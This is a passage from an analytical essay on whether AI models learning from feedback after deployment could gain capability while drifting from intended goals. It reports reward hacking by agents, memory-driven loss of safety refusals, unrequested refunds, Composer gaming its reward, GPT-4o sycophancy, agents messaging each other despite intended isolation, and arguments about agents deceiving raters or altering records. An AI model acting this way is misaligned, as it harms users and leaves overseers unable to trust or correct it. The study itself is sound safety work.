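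The gap is still smaller than in evolution. Jiang and colleagues' update uses the probability of each action given the record of earlier attempts, so it depends on what happened in those attempts. If a mine explodes and the model avoids that square in the next game, training can strengthen that particular response to the explosion. Natural selection could not single out one response in this way. The developer also has all the transcripts and could use them for self-distillation or output prediction.

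Premise 3 is therefore weak as a claim about training. Outcome rewards leave out much of what feedback could teach, but less than natural selection does, and developers can recover some of what they miss. The gap can become much larger once training ends, because a model that has learned to learn from feedback can keep doing so in conversations that never contribute to another update.

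## Experiments on models that learn from feedback after training

Suppose an AI agent looks up a customer's orders and receives only the first 50, because the database returns long lists one page at a time. The agent reports a total of 50, and a user who knows there are more corrects it. That correction was not part of the model's original training, so anything the model gains from it is the kind of gain premise 3 requires. The model can keep the lesson in the text of the session, in stored notes or in its weights.

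### Where a model can keep a lesson

With in-context learning, the model can request the second page the next time a task requires a full list, but it doesn't retain the lesson after the session ends.

Stored memory carries the lesson into later sessions. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes how one open-source library does this. After each task, a language model reads the record of what happened and writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. Agents tend to rediscover the same things, and five tasks may produce five notes about fetching every page of a list, so the library groups similar lessons and merges each group. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the lessons that seem relevant, adds them to its context, and uses them through ordinary in-context learning.

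Some systems test a lesson before they rely on it. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), an agent can use a new lesson immediately, but it applies the lesson in later episodes only after further observations have matched the lesson's predictions.

To put a lesson into an agent's weights, a system saves the agent's attempts, scores them, trains on them while the agent keeps working, and then loads the new weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) proposes a daily cycle modelled on sleep, in which the model collects corrections in its context during the day and training writes them into the weights at night. It adds that the vast majority of commercial assistants keep their weights frozen.

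### Learning or trying again

A model that solves a puzzle on 10 percent of its attempts has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A success rate that rises with the number of attempts is therefore poor evidence of learning unless the experimenter rules out the effect of having more chances to succeed.

One remedy is to count only a model's first encounter with each task. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), an agent works through a random sequence of tasks that share an environment, such as a code repository. It makes several rounds of attempts at each task, but only the first round counts towards its score, so any improvement has to come from earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents complete five sequences of 100 subtasks and compares their results with those of agents that do each subtask separately. *Recurrent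 Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) allows no repeated trials and measures the gain of models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over the same models without memory.

These designs also test whether a gain lasts from one task to the next. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with weaker controls.

### Improving from a score

In-context reinforcement learning puts the reward into the prompt instead of using it to change the weights. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a task, scored its answer, and repeated the task with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. They alternated between instructing the model to try something different and instructing it to give its best answer based on those answers and scores.

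One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for instance, (7 − 8/8) × 4 works. After 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 percent at least once. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, it solved only 49 percent, so extra attempts explain little of the difference. The instruction to try something different doesn't explain it either, because the model did much worse when given that instruction without scores.

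The scores clearly helped, but GPT-4.1 produced them itself by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24, so it received no information from outside. It was in much the same position as Byrnes's mathematicians, who leave a locked building knowing more than when they entered. Its improvement is therefore weak evidence about feedback from the world, though it is good evidence that a model can build on its own judgments.

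Two other tests used outside feedback. The first was ScienceWorld, a text game about laboratory tasks that awards points for completing parts of an experiment. After enough attempts, the method did about 20 percent better than the alternatives. In the second test, a model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training ended, and was scored on how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. With the method, its scores kept improving over 200 attempts, while scores from independent attempts and from a method based on written self-criticism soon levelled off.

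The abstracts are the clearest case of a model learning something new from a score, because the papers were not in its training data. But the score compared every guess with the hidden answer, and a deployed model rarely gets such a signal. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a follow-up to this work, treats the lack of reliable rewards as a basic obstacle when nobody has supplied the right answers.

In-context reinforcement learning also had a less consistent advantage over other methods in a model that already reasons at length. On problems from one mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning scored 33 percent with in-context reinforcement learning and 23 percent with the best alternative. With extended reasoning, both methods reached 60 percent. On a second competition, the model with extended reasoning scored 83 percent when it criticized and revised its own work and 80 percent with in-context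 reinforcement learning. Perhaps training had already taught the model much of what it could learn from a record of scored attempts.

All of these gains disappear once the record is no longer in the model's context. The method keeps a separate record for each task, so its results do not show whether practice on one task helps with another.

### Building a memory of past cases

*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment-time learning as a third stage of a language model's life cycle, after training. The term covers only learning that leaves the weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents more broadly, to include changes to stored information, weights, or both.

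CASCADE stores past cases and has to choose which to show the model when a new task arrives. It treats this as a contextual bandit problem. In a basic bandit problem, a gambler facing many slot machines has to divide his plays between machines that have paid well and machines he has hardly tried. In the contextual version, he also gets information about the current situation before each play. CASCADE balances using cases that have helped with similar tasks against trying cases whose value is still uncertain. Guo and colleagues prove a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that the average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time.

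Across an unusually wide range of 16 tasks, including medical diagnosis, legal analysis, programming and web search, CASCADE raised the average success rate by 20.9 percent over the same kind of model working without examples. However, a model often does better with any relevant worked example in its prompt, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of learning over time from the benefit of having examples. CASCADE's advantage over other memory systems and over methods that update weights is better evidence that its way of choosing cases works. The guarantee covers only how well the system chooses among its cases, so a system can choose perfectly and still fail at tasks that none of them helps with.

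Stored cases remain available after a session ends, unlike what a model learns only in context. It is less clear whether an elaborate memory is worth having. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested leading models on sequences of related tasks and found that leaving earlier experience in the context worked better than the dedicated learning mechanisms. It concludes that reliable learning during use is still an open problem.

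### Changing the weights during use

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that trains a model while it answers requests. The service saves each conversation with its reward and repeatedly draws small batches of these to update a small set of additional weights. The updated model then handles the next conversations.

In the test, an 8-billion-parameter model, the defender, had to follow several complicated rules while a second model, the attacker, posed as a user and tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The untrained defender followed the rules in 54.3 percent of scenarios without an attacker and 27.2 percent with one. The defender then worked through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. The table shows average compliance in percent and forgetting in percentage points.

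| How the model learned | Later batches it had not yet met | Lost on earlier batches | All batches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE++) | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Policy gradient (PPO) | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The first column of results matters most because the final scores include scenarios the model had already trained on. Self-distillation reached 61.2 percent on batches the model had not yet seen, so neither memorized answers nor repeated attempts can explain the gain. It used text feedback, while the two policy-gradient methods used only numerical rewards. The text feedback probably helped, but the algorithms also differ in other ways.

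In-context learning did no better than a model that learned nothing, which seems to conflict with *Continual Learning Bench*. The results may differ because small models often make poor use of long contexts, or because the attacker in this task kept changing its approach.

Fallah and colleagues show transfer to new scenarios of the same kind, but not to other kinds of work. They also found that reusing each saved conversation for more weight updates helped up to a point, after which training became unstable and performance collapsed.

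A model can also store what it learns in both its weights and its context. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as "fast weights" that absorb the details of a task, and the model's parameters as "slow weights" that hold more general skills. In each cycle, a language model examines failed attempts and revises a group of prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights several times while the model uses those prompts. This is a training method with repeated attempts and a reliable checker, so it doesn't test learning in live use, but it does show whether a gain ends up in the prompt or the weights.

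On a difficult fact-checking task, the trained weights with the improved prompt answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 11.6 percent for the trained weights with the original prompt and 10.6 percent for the original weights with the improved prompt. Much of the ability therefore depended on the prompt, which anyone could read or delete. In mathematics, almost all the gain was in the weights.

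The combined method matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning with 1.4 to 3 times fewer weight updates. This comparison somewhat overstates its efficiency, because the search for prompts also requires attempts. More importantly, the combined method adapted better when the task changed. In a run that switched tasks every 200 updates, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the second task, predicting the output of code, only from 18.5 percent to 21.1 percent, while the combined method reached 39.8 percent. In another test, a model that had first learned mathematics through ordinary reinforcement learning became almost unable to learn fact-checking. This problem, called loss of plasticity, could limit any system that keeps updating its weights from experience.

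### Learning while the world changes

A deployed model needs to learn in different ways to handle a new subject, a corrected fact and a slow trend. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turned existing benchmarks into sequences with each kind of change and compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Most of the sequences supplied labelled examples at each stage, which are a cleaner training signal than users' replies.

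In the first sequence, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that revises the prompt improved results on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. A form of self-distillation preserved more. It trains the model on new examples while keeping its predictions close to those it made after the previous stage. It was the only method that ended at or above its starting accuracy on all three subjects.

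The same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers used four monthly copies of Wikipedia, all later than the model's training data, to test the model on facts that had changed and facts that had not, with scores from 0 to 1. With self-distillation, the model struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Prompt revision gave the highest score on changed facts, though only 0.24, while the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning with GRPO was the only method of updating the weights that did not improve results on one set of facts at the expense of the other.

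GRPO did badly on a task with noisy feedback. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days, training on one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. Accuracy started at around 50 percent. It fell with GRPO, and prompt revision also did worse on future years, but self-distillation raised accuracy on those years to about 62 percent. But the later averages cover very few years, so one unusual year on the stock market could account for much of the rise.

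In a final test, closer to live use, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A 32-billion-parameter model with a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts completed 46.5 percent of three-step chains, up from 32.4 percent without the playbook. An 8-billion-parameter model went from zero to 40 percent, but it trained on a stronger model's successful runs rather than learning from its own mistakes. Success fell as the chains grew longer, and the smaller model completed only 6.7 percent of ten-step chains.

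None of the eight methods did well under every kind of change. All of them ran on a single small model, so their ranking could easily differ on larger ones. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) raises the concern that repeated feedback may lead an agent to adopt narrow shortcuts, such as a fixed answer format or a sequence of actions that works in only one environment.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

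A shortcut can also harm the people an agent is supposed to serve. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that writes posts to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The model's weights never change, so a safety test on isolated prompts would miss the problem.

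In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in agents that improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and summarized the strategies that worked. The researchers then put those summaries in its context and asked it to write malicious code. In another, an automated search revised the sequence of steps that a group of agents used for programming and kept the revisions that improved performance. In a third, the researchers gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each case had received.

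Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and judge each case independently, and they added a safety instruction to the revised sequence of steps. The table gives all results in percent.

| Source of the change | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
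| Summaries of coding strategies | Malicious requests fulfilled | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Revised sequence of steps | Malicious requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Revised sequence of steps | Malicious requests fulfilled | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| Records of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

The changes are large, and the remedies reversed only part of them, but the causes differ. No one had rewarded the agents for helping attackers. The revised sequence of steps produced three solutions and tended to choose the most detailed one, which is sensible for ordinary programming but often the most harmful choice for a malicious request.

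The coding summaries also came from harmless work, yet refusals fell by 45 percentage points. It is unclear whether the lessons themselves caused this, because a long passage about solving programming problems might make a model more willing to write any code, whatever the passage contains. A comparison with equally long summaries from unrelated work would help to settle the question, much as the coin-flip rewards of Che and colleagues did for prediction training.

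The records of past cases show the influence of feedback more directly. A customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The agents behaved safely in the same cases without memory, so the records must have made the difference. However, the researchers wrote those records themselves, so the 71.8 percent shows how easily a misleading history can sway a model but doesn't estimate how often ordinary use produces one.

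To see whether a misleading history could arise through interaction, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The study used one scenario with ten test questions per check, so the timing means little, but the cause is unusually clear from the records.

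Checking lessons against later experience might not prevent this. The agent's rule that refunds lead to high ratings is probably true, so later conversations would confirm it, and a system that favors confirmed lessons would rely on it more. The rule is harmful because a high rating is a poor measure of what the business wants.

Updating a model's weights can also weaken its safe behaviour. In tests by Shao and colleagues, every model that had trained on tasks it generated itself had lower safety scores, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. After such training, one agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Additional safety training raised another model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original score.

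Feedback received during use can also improve a model's conduct. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, the defender learned to follow its operator's rules under pressure because it was rewarded for doing so. None of these experiments shows whether a model's aims changed along with its behaviour. Where an agent became unsafe through its memory, removing the memory restored its earlier behaviour, but this is not possible once the lesson is in the weights.

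### How these gains compare with the human case

Models can improve from feedback that was not part of their original training. The best evidence comes from *CLaaS*, where a model rose to 61 percent on new scenarios, while a model that kept its examples only in context reached 28 percent. In that limited sense, the gap in premise 3 exists.

The human case requires gains that accumulate across many subjects. In the simple model of culture, accumulation depended on how much each generation retained and how far existing knowledge led to new discoveries. These experiments mostly measure how much a model gains on the current task. Where they measure retention, it ranges from almost none of the gain, for the revised prompts that lost their financial skill, to most of it, in *CLaaS*. The effect of earlier learning on later learning is the least studied, and it can be harmful. In one experiment,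 training in mathematics left a model nearly unable to learn fact-checking.

The models also start out very capable. A model that improves at the Game of 24 already has arithmetic, English and the idea of a strategy, because it was pretrained directly on the content of human knowledge. Natural selection gave human infants nothing comparable. Learning after training would have to contribute far more than it does in these experiments to matter as much for models as lifetime learning and culture did for people.

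Weight updates complicate the comparison further because a service that trains on users' replies observes those replies directly. Notes that stay on a customer's own computer are closer to the toolmaker's experience.

Most of the detailed results come from models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models may learn better from the same feedback. *Continual Learning Bench* did test leading models, and its conclusion is some evidence that size alone had not solved the problem by mid-2026.

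### Hundreds of tasks and months of use

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists one benchmark for learned skills with 20 tasks and another with 166. An agent at work could get through that many tasks in a few days. If Shao and colleagues had stopped their simulation after 50 rounds, they would have reported stable behaviour.

Tests are especially likely to miss rare events. If an agent learns a harmful rule from one conversation in 1,000, a test with 100 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including such a conversation. A shared memory that receives 1,000 conversations a day has a 63 percent chance of receiving one on the first day, and a more than 99.9 percent chance within a week. That harmful rule could then affect everyone whose agent uses the memory.

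Over months, an agent's behaviour also changes the feedback it gets. An agent that hands out refunds attracts customers who want refunds, and their ratings strengthen the habit. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks cannot reproduce this loop. Many experiments also reset the agent between sequences of tasks, erasing what it has learned. This makes comparisons fair but prevents mistakes from building up. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures how each new lesson changes the agent's performance on other families of tasks, which is a partial safeguard.

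Both improvement and harm can go unnoticed in short runs. On a creative-writing task, Song, Moeini and colleagues found at first that a model criticizing its own drafts did as well as one learning from scores. When they extended both runs by 50 attempts, the model learning from scores kept improving, while the self-criticizing model levelled off and then got worse.

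## What happens to feedback in deployed AI systems

What a deployed model gains from feedback depends partly on what its developer does with the data. Suppose a coding agent rewrites an online shop's code for calculating delivery dates. One test fails because the new code uses the same time zone for all customers. The agent reads the error message and corrects the code, and the user tells it to store all dates in universal time from now on.

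The agent can use both the error and the instruction for the rest of the session. The table shows what can happen to the failed test after the session. The outer process here is the training of the company's models, including its staff's decisions about that training.

| What happens to the failed test | What it can change | Grade of observation |
|---|---|---|
| The session ends and nobody keeps a record | Nothing | Unobserved |
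| The agent saves a note about it | Later sessions that load the note | Unobserved, unless the note enters training |
| An employee reads about it | Whatever the employee decides to change | Observed directly if its content leads to a change in training, otherwise unobserved |
| The company trains a model on the session | The weights of that model | Observed directly |
| It lowers a score that helps the company choose between models | Which model the company keeps | Observed through outcomes |

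A company's logs can contain much more than its training algorithm uses. Suppose an engineer reads the transcript of a failed test, realizes that time zones are a common problem, and writes new training exercises about them. The content of the failure has then affected training, because a transcript about missing files would have led her to write different exercises. Natural selection has no counterpart to this engineer, since nobody studies a toolmaker's mistakes and edits her children's genes to correct them.

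Companies often choose between two versions of a model with an A/B test, which compares results from two groups of users, each given a different version. The choice conveys at most one bit of information, however many conversations lie behind it. A failed software test in a coding session affects the choice only if it changes something the company measures, such as the customer's rating. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks users how the session is going, and Anthropic records only the rating they give in reply. Of the ways companies handle feedback, reducing it to a measure like this most resembles natural selection, where the measure is the number of offspring. Even a session that nobody saved could have an effect if a frustrated customer cancelled a subscription and the company noticed the drop in sales. Feedback with no influence is therefore probably rarer than privacy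 settings suggest.

### What memory features keep

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts each session with an empty context and then loads two kinds of text. The user writes one, a file of standing instructions. The agent writes the other, which consists of notes on the user's preferences and corrections, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. The agent leaves out anything it could work out again from the code, including bug fixes. In the example, it would probably save the customer's instruction about universal time but not the repair that made the test pass.

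The agent's notes stay on the customer's machine until the customer or the agent edits or deletes them. Each new session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is less, and the agent opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. Lessons in these notes do not spread to other customers, or even to the same customer's other computers. A team can share the instruction file, however, by storing it with its shared code. If someone adds the rule about universal time to that file, every colleague's agent will load it, which is a small form of cultural transmission that requires no training.

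ChatGPT's memory has a wider reach. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, it mostly saved details that users asked it to remember. A year later the company added a background process that reviews past chats and decides what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version, released in 2026, that updates its notes as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

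Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's published scores for ChatGPT's memory in 2025 and 2026. Recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. OpenAI chose the tests and ran them on its own product. Because the tests measure how well ChatGPT remembers details such as a person's camera or diet, the higher scores are evidence of better-informed answers but hardly show that it is becoming more skilled at photography or nutrition.

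These features don't require any change to the weights. Anthropic describes its notes as context, and OpenAI uses the same word for what ChatGPT's memory supplies to a conversation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes weight changes only as part of training, but neither company states that the weights stay fixed during a conversation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post, says this is true of all frontier models and compares them to people who cannot form new memories and rely on notebooks. It argues that fixed weights are practical because a company can answer many users at once much more efficiently with one shared set than with a different set for each user. The claim fits what the companies describe, though it comes from an outsider.

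### When conversations enter training

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, it does not train on data from business, enterprise and education customers or from developers who use its API. These customers can choose to share data, which OpenAI uses to measure the quality of its models and guide later training. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for whether training can use additional material from the customer's coding environment. The description of this material is too general to tell whether it includes the output of a failed test.

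Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company trains on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it. If its systems flag a conversation for a safety review, Anthropic may also use it to train models for its safety team. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation.

If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years after such a rating and may also train on it. A one-bit rating can therefore give the company access to thousands of words of context, including error messages and the user's corrections.

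Feedback can also remain unobserved for years and then enter training. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. If the user later withdraws permission, Anthropic leaves the stored conversations out of future training runs but does not remove them from runs already started or from finished models.

Most of these rules cover what the companies may do, not what they actually do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. But neither it nor Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the share of conversations used or how long they take to reach a new model. Users cannot easily check. According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Claude Code users have no page showing which transcripts Anthropic's servers hold, and the same seemed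 to be true of Codex and Google's Gemini. A promise to exclude business data is easier to rely on than a vague permission to use personal data, since customers could sue if the promise were broken.

Premise 3 is therefore stronger for deployment than it was for training. When a business customer's agent learns something from a failed test, what it learned normally never reaches the AI company's training algorithm. But this is because customers want privacy and companies agreed to it. The lessons agents keep are also mostly short notes, far from the knowledge people accumulate over a lifetime.

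### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, deliberately trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process; Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026. Cursor gives customers the current version of the model, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights and tests the new version to check that it is not significantly worse. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

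Companies use live feedback mainly because customers are hard to simulate. A company can build a close copy of a programmer's computer, but a model that simulates the programmer will make mistakes about what real programmers want.

The cycle has to be short because feedback goes out of date. A policy gradient estimates how to improve the model that made the choices, so feedback on an older version is a less reliable guide to improving the current one. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its earlier model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and collect the data for the next step.

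If Cursor completed a training cycle every five hours for a year, it would complete about 1,750. Natural selection would need nearly 44,000 years to go through that many generations, at 25 years each. The model's weights still stay fixed between releases, so a programmer who corrects Composer in the morning might be using a slightly different model by evening, but it won't have changed in response to her alone.

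Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| The customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest but useful, since even a small improvement affects a great many edits. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of customers, the margin of error or the starting rates, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. Two of the measures are also close to the customer reactions that Cursor rewards in training, so the model would be expected to improve on them. The test also does not show that Composer learned from the content of the feedback. Che and colleagues found that even coin-flip rewards could improve a model, and Cursor does not report a comparison with a model trained on random rewards.

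The company also describes two cases in which training exploited a flaw in the reward. In one, the flaw involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so invalid calls were never penalized. Valid attempts at difficult tasks usually failed, and training made them less probable. As a result, Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

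The second case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the customer a question instead. Clarifying questions are often helpful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of replies that contained edits began to fall sharply. The training algorithm had used all of these conversations to increase the reward, but Cursor's staff had to notice the fall in their monitoring data and change the reward themselves.

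Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because real customers complain when a model stops being useful. This holds, they add, only if the reward captures what customers want. They also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. A customer who returns after several hours will judge the finished work instead of each edit, so the feedback would look more like an outcome reward. Jackson and colleagues expect those judgments to be clearer, but a single judgment on hours of work also makes it harder to tell which step went wrong.

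### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

OpenAI published a longer account a few days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and that the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping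 sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the ratings have a weight of *t* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *t*, the flattering reply gets the higher total when

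0.3 · *t* > 0.1 · (1 − *t*)

which is true once *t* exceeds one quarter. Below that weight, training favours the frank reply, and above it, training favours the flattering one. A company could therefore add a signal that is useful on most questions and still reverse what training rewards on some of them. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the sycophantic update. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

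The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it depended on how much users liked the replies at the time. Someone who describes a plan to quit their job and receives enthusiastic support may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI can observe the conversation and the rating, but it may never learn of the regret, which is the most important feedback. In its first account, OpenAI similarly concluded that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

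Feedback from use also helped to end the episode. OpenAI's staff watched early usage and reactions for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B test results are good.

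The episode is strong evidence that the update as a whole made the model worse, since OpenAI withdrew it and had little to gain from admitting the mistake. The evidence on how much the ratings contributed is weaker, because OpenAI called its assessment an early one and did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings. One episode also can't show how often ratings mislead training. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the case is enough to refute the idea that feedback becomes a good guide once a developer can observe it.

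### Messages between agents

Agents can also get feedback from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

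This case shows that one agent's discoveries can reach others without a training update and without the developer intending it. Pope attributes most of the human gain in capability to this kind of sharing. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the case is not evidence about ordinary customer use.

The messages survived, so OpenAI could study them later, but such a large record is hard to use. Three investigators worked at the company for a total of six days and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze. They gave much of this work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the communication was missing from their data. In the strict sense, feedback in the record remains unobserved until someone understands it well enough to change the training, or until the company trains on it.

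The incident shows that agents can share information in this way, but not how common this is or whether training encouraged it. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a company working at Cursor's pace could release more than a hundred new versions of a model in one month.

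## Whether capability gained from unobserved feedback leaves values behind

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to choose treatments, and the agent keeps learning from cases its developer never sees. After a year, it chooses treatments much better than it did at release. Premise 4 concerns whether it still has the goals its developer intended, such as the recovery of its patients. The fact that the developer didn't see those cases is not enough to show whether the agent's goals have changed, so the argument also needs a reason to expect learning to improve an agent's abilities more reliably than it preserves its goals.

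### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that questions about how the world works have something like a single answer. A learner with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and in this sense reality "hits back". But many different goals are compatible with the same accurate picture of the world. If a goal leads to the right actions in every training case, no failed prediction will reveal that it leads to the wrong ones elsewhere.

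Suppose the hospital agent believes that a drug raises blood pressure in one patient in ten, but the true rate is nine in ten. Each patient whose pressure rises multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by nine, so three in a row multiply them by 729. Now suppose the agent has one of two goals, either that patients recover or that their records say they have. While the records are accurate, both goals lead to the same treatments and the same scores, so even a million cases would not change the odds between them. The goals lead to different behaviour only once the agent can alter the records.

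A developer can try to supply the missing correction by scoring the agent's conduct. The MIRI essay gives three reasons why this may fail. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns their ratings perfectly learns the mistakes too. An agent can also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters. And a developer cannot let the agent try the most dangerous actions and then give it a low score.

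Feedback does correct false beliefs more than wrong goals, but the difference is one of degree. Many false medical beliefs lasted for centuries, and people do push back against goals they dislike when they notice them. More importantly, a goal doesn't get worse just because nothing corrects it. If the hospital agent starts out wanting its patients to recover, a million uninformative cases won't change that goal either. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires either that training has already produced the wrong goal or that something later moves the agent away from the right one. He expects the former, on the evidence that selection for reproduction did not produce people who pursue reproduction for its own sake.

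### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to be good evidence about it, so he replaces selection with a fictional designer called Ev. Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on their genes as successfully as possible. She gives them a brain that learns, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests some groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design, then leaves and returns in 2025.

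In the environments where humans evolved, their behavior mostly served genetic fitness, although none of them had any idea what that was. Even now, hardly anyone wants genetic fitness itself. If people did, men would pay their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. The drives that evolved in those earlier environments still work, but people now satisfy them in ways that didn't exist then, such as eating ice cream and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. People also take drugs to suppress their hunger.

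Ev resembles a programmer more closely than natural selection does, because she deliberately chooses the learning method and the rewards, and tests them. The story therefore depends on the supervisor being absent and on the learners' own inventions repeatedly putting them in situations their designer never tested, not on selection being slow or on how few bits of information it can use. Byrnes expects AI systems that can invent things on their own to keep putting themselves in such situations too.

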